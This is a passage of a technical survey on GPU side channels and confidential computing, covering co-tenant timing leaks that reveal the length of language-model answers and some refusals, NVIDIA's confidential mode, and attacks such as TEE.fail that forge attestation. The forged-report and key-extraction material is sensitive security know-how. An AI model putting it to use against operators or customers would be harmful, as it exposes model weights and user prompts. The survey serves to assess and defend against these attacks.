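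They also built both virtual machines themselves, inside a single rented server with four GPUs. The experiment shows that the hardware can leak information between virtual machines, but not that Google would give GPUs on the same link to two different customers.

### Separate GPUs on one host

Two customers with a GPU each may share the server's main memory, called host memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker on one GPU repeatedly read its own data in host memory. These reads took longer when a victim on another GPU wrote to host memory. The attacker needed no counters, special permissions or link between the GPUs.

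The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU writes to. At the same data rate, writes spread over a large area caused a clear delay, while repeated writes to a small area caused almost none. Song and colleagues attribute this to the server's IOMMU, which must look up more memory addresses when the victim uses more pages. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The effect disappeared when they turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

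The researchers used the channel to estimate the length of a language model's answers. The delays last as long as the model is generating text, so they last longer for longer answers. When the attacker could tell where each request began and ended, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. But in tests on three larger models, the attacker could separate the requests in only six of nine runs. The 0.99 also comes from tests in which the researchers set the length of each answer. When the length was left to one model, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80.

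Length can also reveal that a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its other answers. In two of three runs with Qwen2.5-14B, the attacker recognized refusals with 65% and 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the third run, the attacker couldn't distinguish refusals from other answers. The method was unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B and didn't work for Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden questions at full length.

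The attack also depends on the victim's setup. These models ran on software meant for GPUs with too little memory of their own, which kept some of the weights in host memory and caused steady traffic. Requests also had to be about two seconds apart. Song and colleagues found no leak from vLLM with LMCache, a tool that stores the key-value cache outside the GPU, because its traffic came in short bursts. A busy commercial service would probably be a poor target.

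### What clouds sell and what exclusive use removes

Cloud providers first rented out whole GPUs, then began dividing them to lower the price. Jin and colleagues list four providers that use vGPU to sell virtual machines with part of a GPU: Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr. Customers use these machines for virtual desktops, graphics and games. MIG partitions don't support graphics software, so they mostly run AI training and scientific computing.

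An A10 share usually has 4 to 12 GB of memory. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B need about 16 GB, so even this fairly small language model wouldn't fit without compression. A company serving large models more often rents whole GPUs, which protects it from most of the attacks in this section.

| What the customer rents | What they still share | What attackers recovered without counters |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on a GPU | The processing units, in turns | Network in training, websites, an agent's approval setting |
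| A vGPU share | The processing units and translation caches | Websites, presence of hidden game opponents |
| A MIG partition | Some memory operations and page-moving hardware | Language model in use, token counts, type of program |
| A whole GPU | Host memory, and possibly links | Length of answers, some refusals |
| A whole server | None of these | None of these |

A provider can also protect customers who each have their own GPU by putting them on separate memory controllers. On a two-socket server, Song and colleagues measured an average delay of 336 nanoseconds when the attacker and the victim used the same controller and 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. That server had one group of GPUs per socket, so this method would separate two customers but not six.

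Another possible defense, which Kim and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is to give every program turns of equal length. vGPU can schedule equal shares of time, but its default is a "best effort" policy under which the virtual machines compete for time.

An attacker also has to get onto the victim's GPU or server. Jin et al. and Zhang et al. both assume the attacker already has. Earlier researchers placed their programs on the same servers as chosen victims on Google Cloud Run, but a provider with thousands of GPUs has many places where an attacker's program could land away from the victim. On a company or university server with only a few GPUs, an attacker may share one with the victim without trying.

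### Compared with physical access

A co-tenant learns much less about a model than someone who can reach the hardware. None of these attacks by co-tenants recovered any weights, whereas the Hermes attack copied entire networks from the PCIe link. Most of the co-tenant attacks only identify a workload from a list of known programs or models. Attacks using the power-cable sensor and the ModelSpy antenna reconstructed layers of networks that were not in their classifiers' training data.

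A co-tenant sees less than a probe or an interposer mainly because its timing is coarser. In Chen's measurements, Qwen-2.5-7B launched about 283 kernels per token and took 17 to 21 milliseconds per token, so a 2-millisecond time slice would contain around 30 kernels. A co-tenant that times whole slices sees only the combined length of those kernels, while a probe or an interposer can often follow one kernel at a time. *Behind Bars* comes closer because it detects kernel launches, but a launch doesn't reveal the size of a layer or the values in it.

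The gap is smaller for information about users. Attackers on a shared machine have identified websites, estimated the length of answers and sometimes detected refusals. An attacker with an antenna can also count output tokens, but someone has to carry the antenna within range of the GPU. A co-tenant can be in another country and needs only an account, though they can't choose who shares the machine with them.

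## When the administrator is the adversary

On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy a model without using a side channel. Renting a virtual machine with a whole GPU doesn't prevent this, because the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machine and the host can still access the GPU.

The host reaches the GPU through base address registers (BARs), which map parts of the GPU into the host's address space so that host software can read and write them like ordinary memory. One BAR leads to the GPU's control registers and another to its memory. Gu and colleagues note that administrators can use both freely when confidential computing is off. The GPU holds the weights unencrypted, so an administrator with this access can copy them at any time, not only while the model loads.

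Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that technicians can log in to it to get a virtual screen and keyboard, update firmware, and read temperatures and performance counters. Someone can therefore have an administrator's powers over a server without an account on its operating system.

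### A virtual machine the host can't read

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode only works with a CPU that can create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The CPU gives each confidential virtual machine a temporary key, encrypts its data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Programs inside the machine run as usual, but an administrator who copies its memory gets only encrypted data.

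The GPU can't read this private memory either, so it exchanges data with the virtual machine through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that both of them and the host can read. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights or a prompt and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe and decrypts it in its own memory. Results return the same way. An administrator who reads the buffer and a technician who records the PCIe link therefore see the same ciphertext.

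The software encrypts each message using the key and a counter that changes for every message. Otherwise, sending the same prompt twice would produce the same ciphertext, and an administrator could tell that someone had repeated a question. Both ends keep their own count, so the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker sends again. Each message also carries an authentication tag that reveals any tampering.

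An H100 uses 44 keys for this traffic. Its management processor and security processor have six each. Its eight copy engines have four each, one for each direction at each of two software privilege levels.

Staging buffers require extra copying and encryption in software, and developers can overlook data that needs protection. NVIDIA plans an alternative for Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation. The GPU would read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the PCIe hardware would encrypt the link. The CPU and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must also support this.

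Direct access has been slow to arrive. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list single-GPU confidential mode only with staging buffers for both GPU generations. Gu and colleagues report the same for the later 590 driver series. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and its developers plan to add more.

When a model is too large for one GPU, data also travels between GPUs over NVLink. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get because the technology is proprietary. Blackwell GPUs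 do encrypt NVLink traffic.

### Unencrypted memory behind a firewall

The H100 protects decrypted data in its memory with access control rather than encryption. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPU can set aside about 90% of its memory as a protected region that the host can't read. Once a processing unit has used this region, the GPU blocks that unit from memory outside the region, so a program can't simply copy secrets to memory the host can read. The GPU erases its memory and keys before another customer gets it.

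A firewall also hides most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 4.2 million register locations on an H100 from the host. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 1,042 did. Most of the others returned zero, so the host can't tell whether a register is blocked or doesn't exist. NVIDIA hasn't published what the 1,042 readable registers contain, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why those registers need to stay readable.

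### Attestation and the developer mode

The administrator still controls the machine and can turn confidential mode off, install old firmware or swap one GPU for another. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, but signed firmware can have known flaws. Customers therefore need attestation, a signed report from the hardware that lets them verify its identity and state.

Each NVIDIA GPU has a unique secret key built into the chip at the factory. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create another key, which it uses to sign its reports. Software in the customer's virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that links the GPU to NVIDIA, and queries an NVIDIA service for any that have been revoked. The software then compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values. CUDA programs can run only after these checks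 succeed.

The customer needs the CPU's report on the virtual machine as well as the GPU's own report. A confidential GPU attached to an ordinary virtual machine would protect very little, because the host could read the data before encryption. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports in one procedure.

Confidential mode disables the performance counters, so NVIDIA also provides CC-DevTools, a mode for developers who need them, which keeps encryption on but makes the counters available. A model running in this mode may look fully protected from inside the virtual machine, but anyone who can read the counters could learn much about its kernels.

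A customer should therefore check which mode the GPU is in before sending a model. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether the attestation report distinguishes CC-DevTools from the full mode. Gu, Stephen and colleagues write that the report includes the GPU's current security settings, which suggests that it does. The customer's software would still have to check the mode and reject CC-DevTools.

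### Which attackers the design covers

NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker with physical or remote access who controls the host's firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. This attacker can record and change PCIe traffic, install different GPU firmware, and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. The model excludes denial of service because an administrator can always cut the power.

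Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks into "basic" ones, which the design should withstand, and "sophisticated" ones, which it excludes. Their basic attacks include interposers on PCIe and on the server's DDR memory, the removable modules used by the CPU. Gu and colleagues give opening the GPU's package and probing the connections to the memory inside as examples of excluded attacks. The layers in the package are so dense that an attacker would probably destroy the chip, and NVIDIA relies on this difficulty when it leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted.

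It is less clear where electromagnetic emissions belong. The white paper's discussion of side channels covers the management controller, a debugging port and the performance counters, but not radiation or power. Gu and colleagues mention an electromagnetic attack but group it with attacks that typically require direct access to the same GPU as the victim. An antenna in the next room doesn't need that access, and encrypting the PCIe link doesn't change the signal the antenna receives.

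### What Gu and colleagues found still exposed

Gu and colleagues examined six paths between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, using drivers from the 550 and 570 series. They found the bulk data encrypted wherever they could check, but the host could still read or change some of the information around it.

| Data path | What the host can still learn or change |
|---|---|
| Management commands | Their number, order and progress; the host can also alter queue positions |
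| Small transfers by the management processor | Approximate size, from timing |
| Memory fault reports | When a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Queue positions and completion signals in the setup channel |
| Erasing GPU memory | The erase commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

These leaks mostly show when the driver is managing the GPU or freeing memory, and none of them exposes weights or prompts. In a slide presentation of the work, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it".

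An administrator could also interfere with the queues by changing the stored positions, which might make the GPU repeat a management command, skip one or execute commands in a different order. They couldn't change the commands themselves without detection. In their 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues treated a similar attack on the unified memory queue as denial of service, which is out of scope. In the 2026 version, they say that it could partly undermine the integrity of the computation, but they don't demonstrate an attack that steals a model this way.

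Gu and colleagues may underestimate the risk from fault reports. They call it low because faults are infrequent, which is true of faults caused by programming errors, such as reading an invalid address. But programs that use unified memory also cause faults in normal operation, and the UMProbe attack relied partly on the timing of those faults. An administrator who could see each new fault might get some of the same information, although Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

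The last row is the most important gap for an AI company, because the CUDA software handles kernel launches and moves the weights.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but neither version of their paper includes a reply, and a limited search found no public response. Newer drivers have two separate keys for erasing memory, one that signs the commands and one that isn't in use yet. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use the second key to encrypt the commands.

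### Extracting keys from encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers announced WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on the CPU side of confidential computing. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. All three use an interposer between a memory module and its socket.

WireTap, published on September 30, attacks Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack used less than $1,000 of hardware and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false attestation reports. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, then uses the overlap to extract secrets. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reported that the two attacks affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

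Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack on October 28, 2025, which they summarize in *TEE.fail* (2026). The attack extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and to Intel's TDX. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. RAND ranks $1,000 as the budget of a hobbyist hacker, though developing the method took a team of university researchers.

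The attacks exploit the deterministic memory encryption of server CPUs, a weakness that the staging buffers avoid. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. If a program writes "yes", then "no", then "yes" to one location under the same key, the first and third ciphertexts are identical.

| What the program writes | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a changing counter |
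|---|---|---|
| Yes | A7 | A7 |
| No | 3C | 3C |
| Yes | A7 | E1 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see that the first and third values match without decrypting them. An observer who also knows what the program wrote first can work out all three. TEE.fail recovers a signing key in this way. While signing, the software repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which entry it reads. By matching the ciphertexts to the entries, Chuang and colleagues worked out the key from a single signature.

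The method suits data with few possible values. It would work poorly for reading a model's weights directly, because the CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each large enough for eight 16-bit weights. Such a block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many for an observer to list. But an attacker who can forge attestation may not need to read encrypted weights.

TEE.fail required both physical and administrator access. The interposer could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and controlled the timing of the protected program. Someone who installed an interposer without access to the host's software would find the attack much harder.

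### What a forged report means for a GPU

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status. With it, they could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They could also use the key on another computer, so an attacker doesn't have to touch the customer's server. One person could extract a key from a machine at home and give it to a cloud administrator who never enters the server room.

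An attacker can undermine GPU attestation without compromising the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 news report, explains that NVIDIA's attestation reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. When they paired it with a forged CPU report, the checking software accepted both the CPU and the GPU as protected.

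The researchers demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running both a notebook-hosting tool and a language model interface without any protection.

An AI company might keep its weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. If an administrator forges the CPU report and borrows a GPU report, the company sends the key to an ordinary virtual machine. The administrator can then copy the weights from host or GPU memory, as on any other server. A user who relied on the same reports would expose their prompts in the same way.

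A forged report affects customers who connect to a false machine. It doesn't by itself decrypt the memory of a genuine confidential virtual machine that is already running. But Chuang and colleagues also extracted secrets directly from such environments, including signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to those processors to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext from an interposer.

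When the researchers announced TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD cites the 2020 technical paper for SEV-SNP, which had already set this limit.

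The reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the company that owns the building. A large cloud provider can control who enters its server rooms, so memory encryption still protects against a hacked hypervisor or an employee who has only remote access. Even this customer needs to watch for keys stolen from machines elsewhere, because a check that accepts any genuine Intel processor would also accept a report forged with one of those keys.

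For a customer who distrusts the owner, the reply excludes the attacker who worries them, since the owner can open the server, install an interposer and control the host's software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the customer has to trust the operator not to open the server.

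The problem is clearest in blockchain networks. Some let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, without checking where the machine is or who owns or operates it. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secrets and profit from users' trades without detection. The same concern applies to an AI company that rents GPUs from a competitor or a small provider it knows little about.

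NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against DDR memory interposers as a goal, but the CPU makers NVIDIA depends on for that protection exclude such attacks from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's threat model could reasonably think the whole system was safe from interposer attacks, which work against the CPU side.

### Fixes since 2025

The memory encryption on existing servers is hard to change. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption engine by updating the microcode, the CPU's internal instructions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware solution isn't realistic.

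Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but it supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory, while Intel wanted up to 1 TB on servers. Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues say that combining its protection with large memories needs more research.

Defenses have therefore shifted to checking where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data center. A stricter method accepts only listed CPUs known to be in secure places, so it would also reject reports signed with a key stolen from any other CPU. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements from organizations to reduce the risk of physical attacks.

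These measures make an attack by a stranger harder, but they require the customer to trust the data center's owner again. Some companies already do, even though TDX is supposed to protect customers from a malicious hypervisor. After researchers described another timing attack on TDX in October 2025, the blockchain company Flashbots said in its *T-time attack analysis* (2025) that its products weren't directly affected because it used cloud providers it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor.

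Location checks also don't stop an administrator who can extract keys with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated this on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation of server chips. The attack ran unauthorized code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret from which AMD derives its attestation keys. It required no interposer, so a locked server room wouldn't prevent it.

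Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU reports doesn't solve the problem by itself either. It makes attestation easier, but a CPU report signed with a stolen key would still have a valid signature.

### What confidential mode does to the earlier channels

The table below assumes a genuine system in full confidential mode. With a forged report, the administrator regains all the access they have on an ordinary host.

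| Channel | Effect of confidential mode | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Host access to GPU memory and registers | Closed for protected memory, narrowed for registers | 1,042 readable registers on the H100 |
| Host access to the program's memory | Narrowed | Interposers can exploit repeated ciphertext |
| Model data on PCIe, as in the Hermes attack | Closed for bulk data | Protection of kernel arguments is hard to verify |
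| Size and timing of PCIe traffic | Narrowed | Total volumes, bursts of activity and some queue metadata |
| Data on NVLink | Closed on Blackwell, untouched on Hopper | Size and timing |
| GPU memory addresses, as in DeepSniffer | Untouched | Memory inside the package is very hard to probe |
| Page movements in unified memory | Narrowed | Fault timing and transfer volumes |
| Performance counters | Closed | Developer mode reopens them |
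| Temperature and similar readings | Narrowed | Basic information about the card's health |
| Electromagnetic emissions and power-cable signals | Untouched | The same signals as before |
| Other customers on the same GPU | Closed | NVIDIA's supported modes give each GPU to one virtual machine |
| Delays in shared host memory | Untested | Staging buffers still use this memory |
| Response times seen by remote users | Untouched | Answer times and lengths |

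## Do the assumptions in published attacks hold?

A paper that presents a side-channel attack on a neural network usually rests its case on five premises:

1. An attacker can get the access that the paper assumes.
2. That access doesn't already let the attacker copy the model outright.
3. The experiment measured the signal through the assumed channel, not through a more convenient one.
4. The test workload resembles a model in real use.
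5. What the attacker recovers is worth having.

Readers often have to infer these assumptions. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers by sending them queries. Only a small fraction of the papers stated a threat model explicitly, and some of those didn't follow it in their experiments. The review excludes side-channel attacks because the access they assume is hard to compare with a user's queries, but papers on GPU side channels have some of the same problems.

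### Getting the access

Physical access is a reasonable assumption in the settings of the main published bus attacks. Anyone can buy an edge device, and an insider at a company that licenses a model can open the company's own server. It's harder to tell whether the attacker could attach the necessary instrument.

A 2019 preprint by Hu and colleagues calls bus snooping a "well understood, practical, and low-cost attack" and cites three works in support: an attack on Microsoft's Xbox console, an attack on encryption keys that a PC keeps inside its CPU, and a tool that records traffic to a computer's main memory. None of the three probed a graphics card's memory. In 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail strengthened the claim for main memory by showing that interposers for server memory sockets can be built for under $1,000. A graphics card's memory chips have no sockets, so those interposers wouldn't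 fit them.

The later DeepSniffer paper also describes an attack that picks up electromagnetic emissions instead of tapping the bus. Hu and colleagues expect the emissions to give the read and write volumes but not the addresses, which limits the attack to networks whose layers form a simple chain. They cite earlier work on measuring memory activity through emissions, but didn't record any emissions themselves.

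Attacks that use a profiler depend on the machine's settings. InferNet works only where ordinary users can still run a profiler, and Anwar and colleagues don't say how many cloud platforms allow this.

Antenna attacks need the least access, and press coverage has exaggerated them the most. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes someone walking down a hallway with a backpack and leaving with the blueprint of the model running on that floor. The receiver in ModelSpy does fit in a backpack, and Xiao and colleagues did record through a wall, but they tested five consumer graphics cards, not AI servers. The story is plausible for an office where a developer runs a model on a desktop computer, but much less so for a data center with hundreds of GPUs in metal racks.

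### When the attacker could simply copy the model

An administrator on an ordinary host has little use for a side channel. Copying a 16 GB model over a network that carries one gigabit per second takes about two minutes:

16 × 8 ÷ 1 = 128 seconds.

InferNet takes less than a minute to profile a program and identify its architecture. With another minute, an administrator could obtain the whole model, including its architecture.

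InferNet assumes an attacker who has the executable file containing the model but not administrator access. Unless the program is tied to one machine, the attacker can copy the file and use the model elsewhere without learning its architecture. Profiling is most useful when encryption or a license check stops the attacker from reading or moving the file.

The second premise is also a problem for attacks that infer a model's architecture from bus traffic. In UMProbe, the attacker uses a PCIe interposer to count how many bytes of weights move to the GPU for each layer. The GPU in the experiment had no link encryption, so an interposer that could count those bytes could also record them. The Hermes attack had copied whole models this way two years earlier. UMProbe would have been more convincing if it had assumed an encrypted link that still revealed the byte counts.

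Hu and colleagues do make that assumption in DeepSniffer, and say their attack works even if the data is encrypted. This case was hypothetical in 2020, because ordinary GPUs couldn't decrypt PCIe traffic. The H100 can, but its memory is inside the processor's package, where an attacker can't easily read the addresses. The attack would suit a GPU that encrypts its PCIe link but has separate memory chips on the circuit board.

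Jain and colleagues write that anyone with physical access can extract the contents of a GPU's memory without disturbing the running program, but the technique they name involves a modified driver, which requires control of the software as well as the hardware. If physical access were generally enough, nobody who had it would need to measure the GPU's emissions.

Side channels matter most when the attacker has no direct way to read the model. The owner of a locked camera with an integrated GPU can't log in and has no PCIe link to tap. The administrator of a host running a genuine confidential virtual machine sees only encrypted data. For both of them, and for someone in the next room with an antenna, radiation or timing may be the best information available.

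### What the experiments measured

The table compares the access each attack assumes with the instrument the researchers used. The candidate set is the list of answers the attack chooses from.

| Attack | Access assumed | Instrument used | GPU | Candidate set | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, by Zhu and colleagues | Interposer on PCIe | PCIe analyzer | GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti, RTX 2080 Ti | Known kernels | Architecture and parameters |
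| DeepSniffer, by Hu and colleagues | Probes on PCIe and the memory bus | Performance counters | Tesla K40 | Seven layer types | Architecture |
| UMProbe, by Wang and colleagues | Interposer on PCIe, spy program on the GPU | Performance counters | Titan RTX | Six layer types | Sequence of layers |
| *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* | Sensor on the power cable | Magnetic sensor | Titan V and others | Known layer types | Architecture |
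| *BarraCUDA* | Probe at the chip | Electromagnetic probe | Jetson Nano, Orin Nano | Possible values of each weight | Up to 9,564 parameters |
| *Kraken*, far field | Antenna up to 1 m away | Antenna | RTX 4090 | 5,106 values of one weight | Rankings for three weights |
| ModelSpy, by Xiao and colleagues | Antenna up to 6 m away | Antenna | Five RTX 30 and 40 cards | Known layer types | Architecture |
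| *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* | Program on the same GPU | Timing of that program | RTX 2080 Ti, 3080, 4090 | 20 networks | Name of the network |
| InferNet, by Anwar and colleagues | Permission to profile | Profiler | Tesla T4, Quadro RTX 8000 | 90 networks | Name of the network |

In seven of the nine cases, the measurements come from the kind of access the attack assumes. The exceptions are DeepSniffer and UMProbe, which assume physical access to buses but take their measurements from counters inside the GPU. Both papers disclose this in a sentence or two about the experimental setup.

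The best defense of this substitution is that it tests the hardest part of the attack, which is inferring a network's layers from kernel durations and memory volumes. Nobody knew whether that would work, whereas engineers already know how to record signals from a bus. If a bus probe supplied the same numbers, the method would give the same answer. Hu and colleagues also added random errors of up to 30% to their measurements and still recovered most of each layer sequence.

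That test is narrow because, according to the preprint, the errors affected only the read and write volumes, and the profiler still marked exactly where each kernel began and ended.

UMProbe depends even more on the quality of the counters. On the score that Wang and colleagues use (variation between layers divided by variation between runs), writes to the GPU's level-2 cache ranked highest, at 873, because the counter's readings varied by less than 0.2% from one run to the next. But the attacker in their threat model can't read this counter and has to estimate the victim's cache activity with a spy program. If those estimates varied by 10% between runs, the score would be

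1.55 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 16.

This is about equal to the score of 17 for kernel duration, which Wang and colleagues consider a blurred signal. The 10% is only an illustration, since they didn't build the spy program. UMProbe's 95% accuracy required the cache measurements, so it's an estimate of what an attacker with very good instruments could do.

Experiments with real probes also had help that an attacker might lack. In one experiment, the board signaled the recorder just before each inference. This is a smaller concern than replacing the probe altogether, because the recorded signal still came through the assumed channel.

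### Test models and deployed models

A deployed model may serve one user or hundreds, and the number affects what an observer sees. Anwar and colleagues tested one all-zero input at a time, because an attacker wouldn't know the victim's batch size. The result may not carry over to a server that batches many requests and changes the batch after every token.

Some signals may persist when a server processes several requests together. Siavashi and colleagues saw no change in the number of thread blocks per kernel with up to eight requests. But they weren't testing an attack, and a busy server can handle far more than eight at once.

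The attacks with antennas and power-cable sensors work best on large batches. Xiao and colleagues used 64 to 784 images at a time, while a security camera or a car usually has to process each frame as it arrives. These products, which outsiders can reach most easily, may therefore give a weaker signal than the test workloads did. Workstations that process large collections of images are closer to the tested conditions.

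Software also changes faster than the published tests. Kernel fusion, for example, removes the separate ReLU kernels that DeepSniffer relies on. Wang and colleagues argue that their analysis still applies when a network combines convolution, normalization and ReLU, because the weights still have to move to the GPU. This argument is good for the weights, but fusion would remove the normalization and ReLU kernels that UMProbe also tries to identify.

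A bigger problem for UMProbe is that its target, neural networks that use unified memory, may have been rare. Wang and colleagues knew of no published examples, so they rewrote much of Darknet, an open-source framework, to use unified memory and tested the attack on their own version. They expected unified memory to become common on devices with little memory.

All nine attacks in the table targeted a model on a single GPU, but large language models often run on several. The closest evidence for that setting is from *NVBleed*, which recognized training programs on up to eight linked GPUs. It chose from a list of 18 programs and didn't reconstruct any layers.

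Nearly all published attacks assume that the attacker can prepare on hardware matching the victim's. This is usually possible, because most GPUs are standard products that anyone can buy or rent. Matching the software is harder, since an outsider may not know the victim's framework or its version. ModelSpy and InferNet lost much of their accuracy when the framework changed, unless the researchers had trained them on both frameworks.

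Some changes in deployed models may make attacks easier. NVIDIA, Arm and Intel have promoted 8-bit floating-point numbers for neural networks, and Horváth and colleagues expect this format to help attackers recover parameters. An 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. This would help less on GPUs that add several products at once, because the attacker then has to guess several weights together.

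### What the recovered information is worth

One way to compare results is to count bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of 90 equally likely architectures yields

log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits,

so an attacker could get the same information from about seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds

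8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits.

| Information | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name of one of 90 equally likely architectures | 6.5 |
| Nine weights of 8 bits | 72 |
| Types of 50 layers, with seven possible types | Up to 140 |
| The 9,564 weights of 16 bits recovered in *BarraCUDA* | 153,024 |
| A small fine-tuned addition to Llama 3.2 1B (524,288 weights of 16 bits) | 8.4 million |
| 8 billion parameters of 16 bits | 128 billion |

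The second row is typical of early work on recovering parameters. Horváth and colleagues found that most parameter attacks recovered a single 3×3 filter, which has nine weights, and didn't explain how to extend the method to networks with millions of weights.

These numbers are upper limits. If half of all products used the same base model and the other 89 models were equally popular, learning the name would give only about 4.2 bits on average. Parameters also contain some redundancy, so developers can often compress a model without making it much worse.

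The number of bits is also a poor measure of value. If the base model is public, an attacker who learns its name can download all 128 billion bits, and only the fine-tuned part is still secret. Anwar and colleagues use this argument to justify identifying architectures instead of extracting parameters. Horváth and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who knows the architecture may be able to substitute publicly available weights for the deployed ones.

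The reply is weaker if the attacker wants the behavior that the company added. In the Llama example, knowing the name still leaves 8.4 million bits unknown, about 55 times as many as *BarraCUDA* recovered. The attack also reveals nothing new if the company has already announced its base model.

Recovering the architecture is more valuable when a network's design isn't public, because the other ways to learn it take a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching for a simple seven-layer design through queries took 40 GPU-days, even though the searcher already knew the number and types of layers.

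Their own evidence that the extracted architectures are useful to an attacker is less conclusive. Images prepared on these close copies of ResNet18 fooled it more often than images prepared on the related models ResNet34, 50, 101 and 152. But the comparison didn't include ResNet18 itself, which an attacker could have downloaded after learning that it was the victim model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reconstructing the layers is better than identifying the model by name.

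How useful imperfect parameters are depends on the network. In simulations by Horváth and colleagues, MobileNet needed a closer match than the 99.75% achieved by the best extraction method they knew of. But DenseNet-121 needed only a 99.7% match to stay above 80% accuracy. Errors also spread through a network. In their MobileNet example, each value in the second layer combines 27 uncertain values from the first, so the typical error grows by a factor of √27, or about 5.

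Even a poor copy of a model can be useful for preparing adversarial inputs, because its errors only have to resemble those of the victim model. A thief who wants to sell the model needs a much better copy.

### Comparing scores

In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers test microarchitectural attacks, which exploit shared parts of a processor such as caches. They examined 83 papers from eight leading security and computer architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked each paper for 19 flaws, such as testing only in highly controlled conditions, testing on a single platform, making unfair comparisons and failing to state what the attack requires, and found an average of 5.72 per paper.

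One researcher assessed each paper and a second checked the result, and they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They judged each paper against its own claims, so an attack on a feature of one Apple chip, for example, didn't need tests on other chips. The review doesn't cover antennas or bus probes, so its average can't be applied to them, but its criteria are useful for any experiment of this kind.

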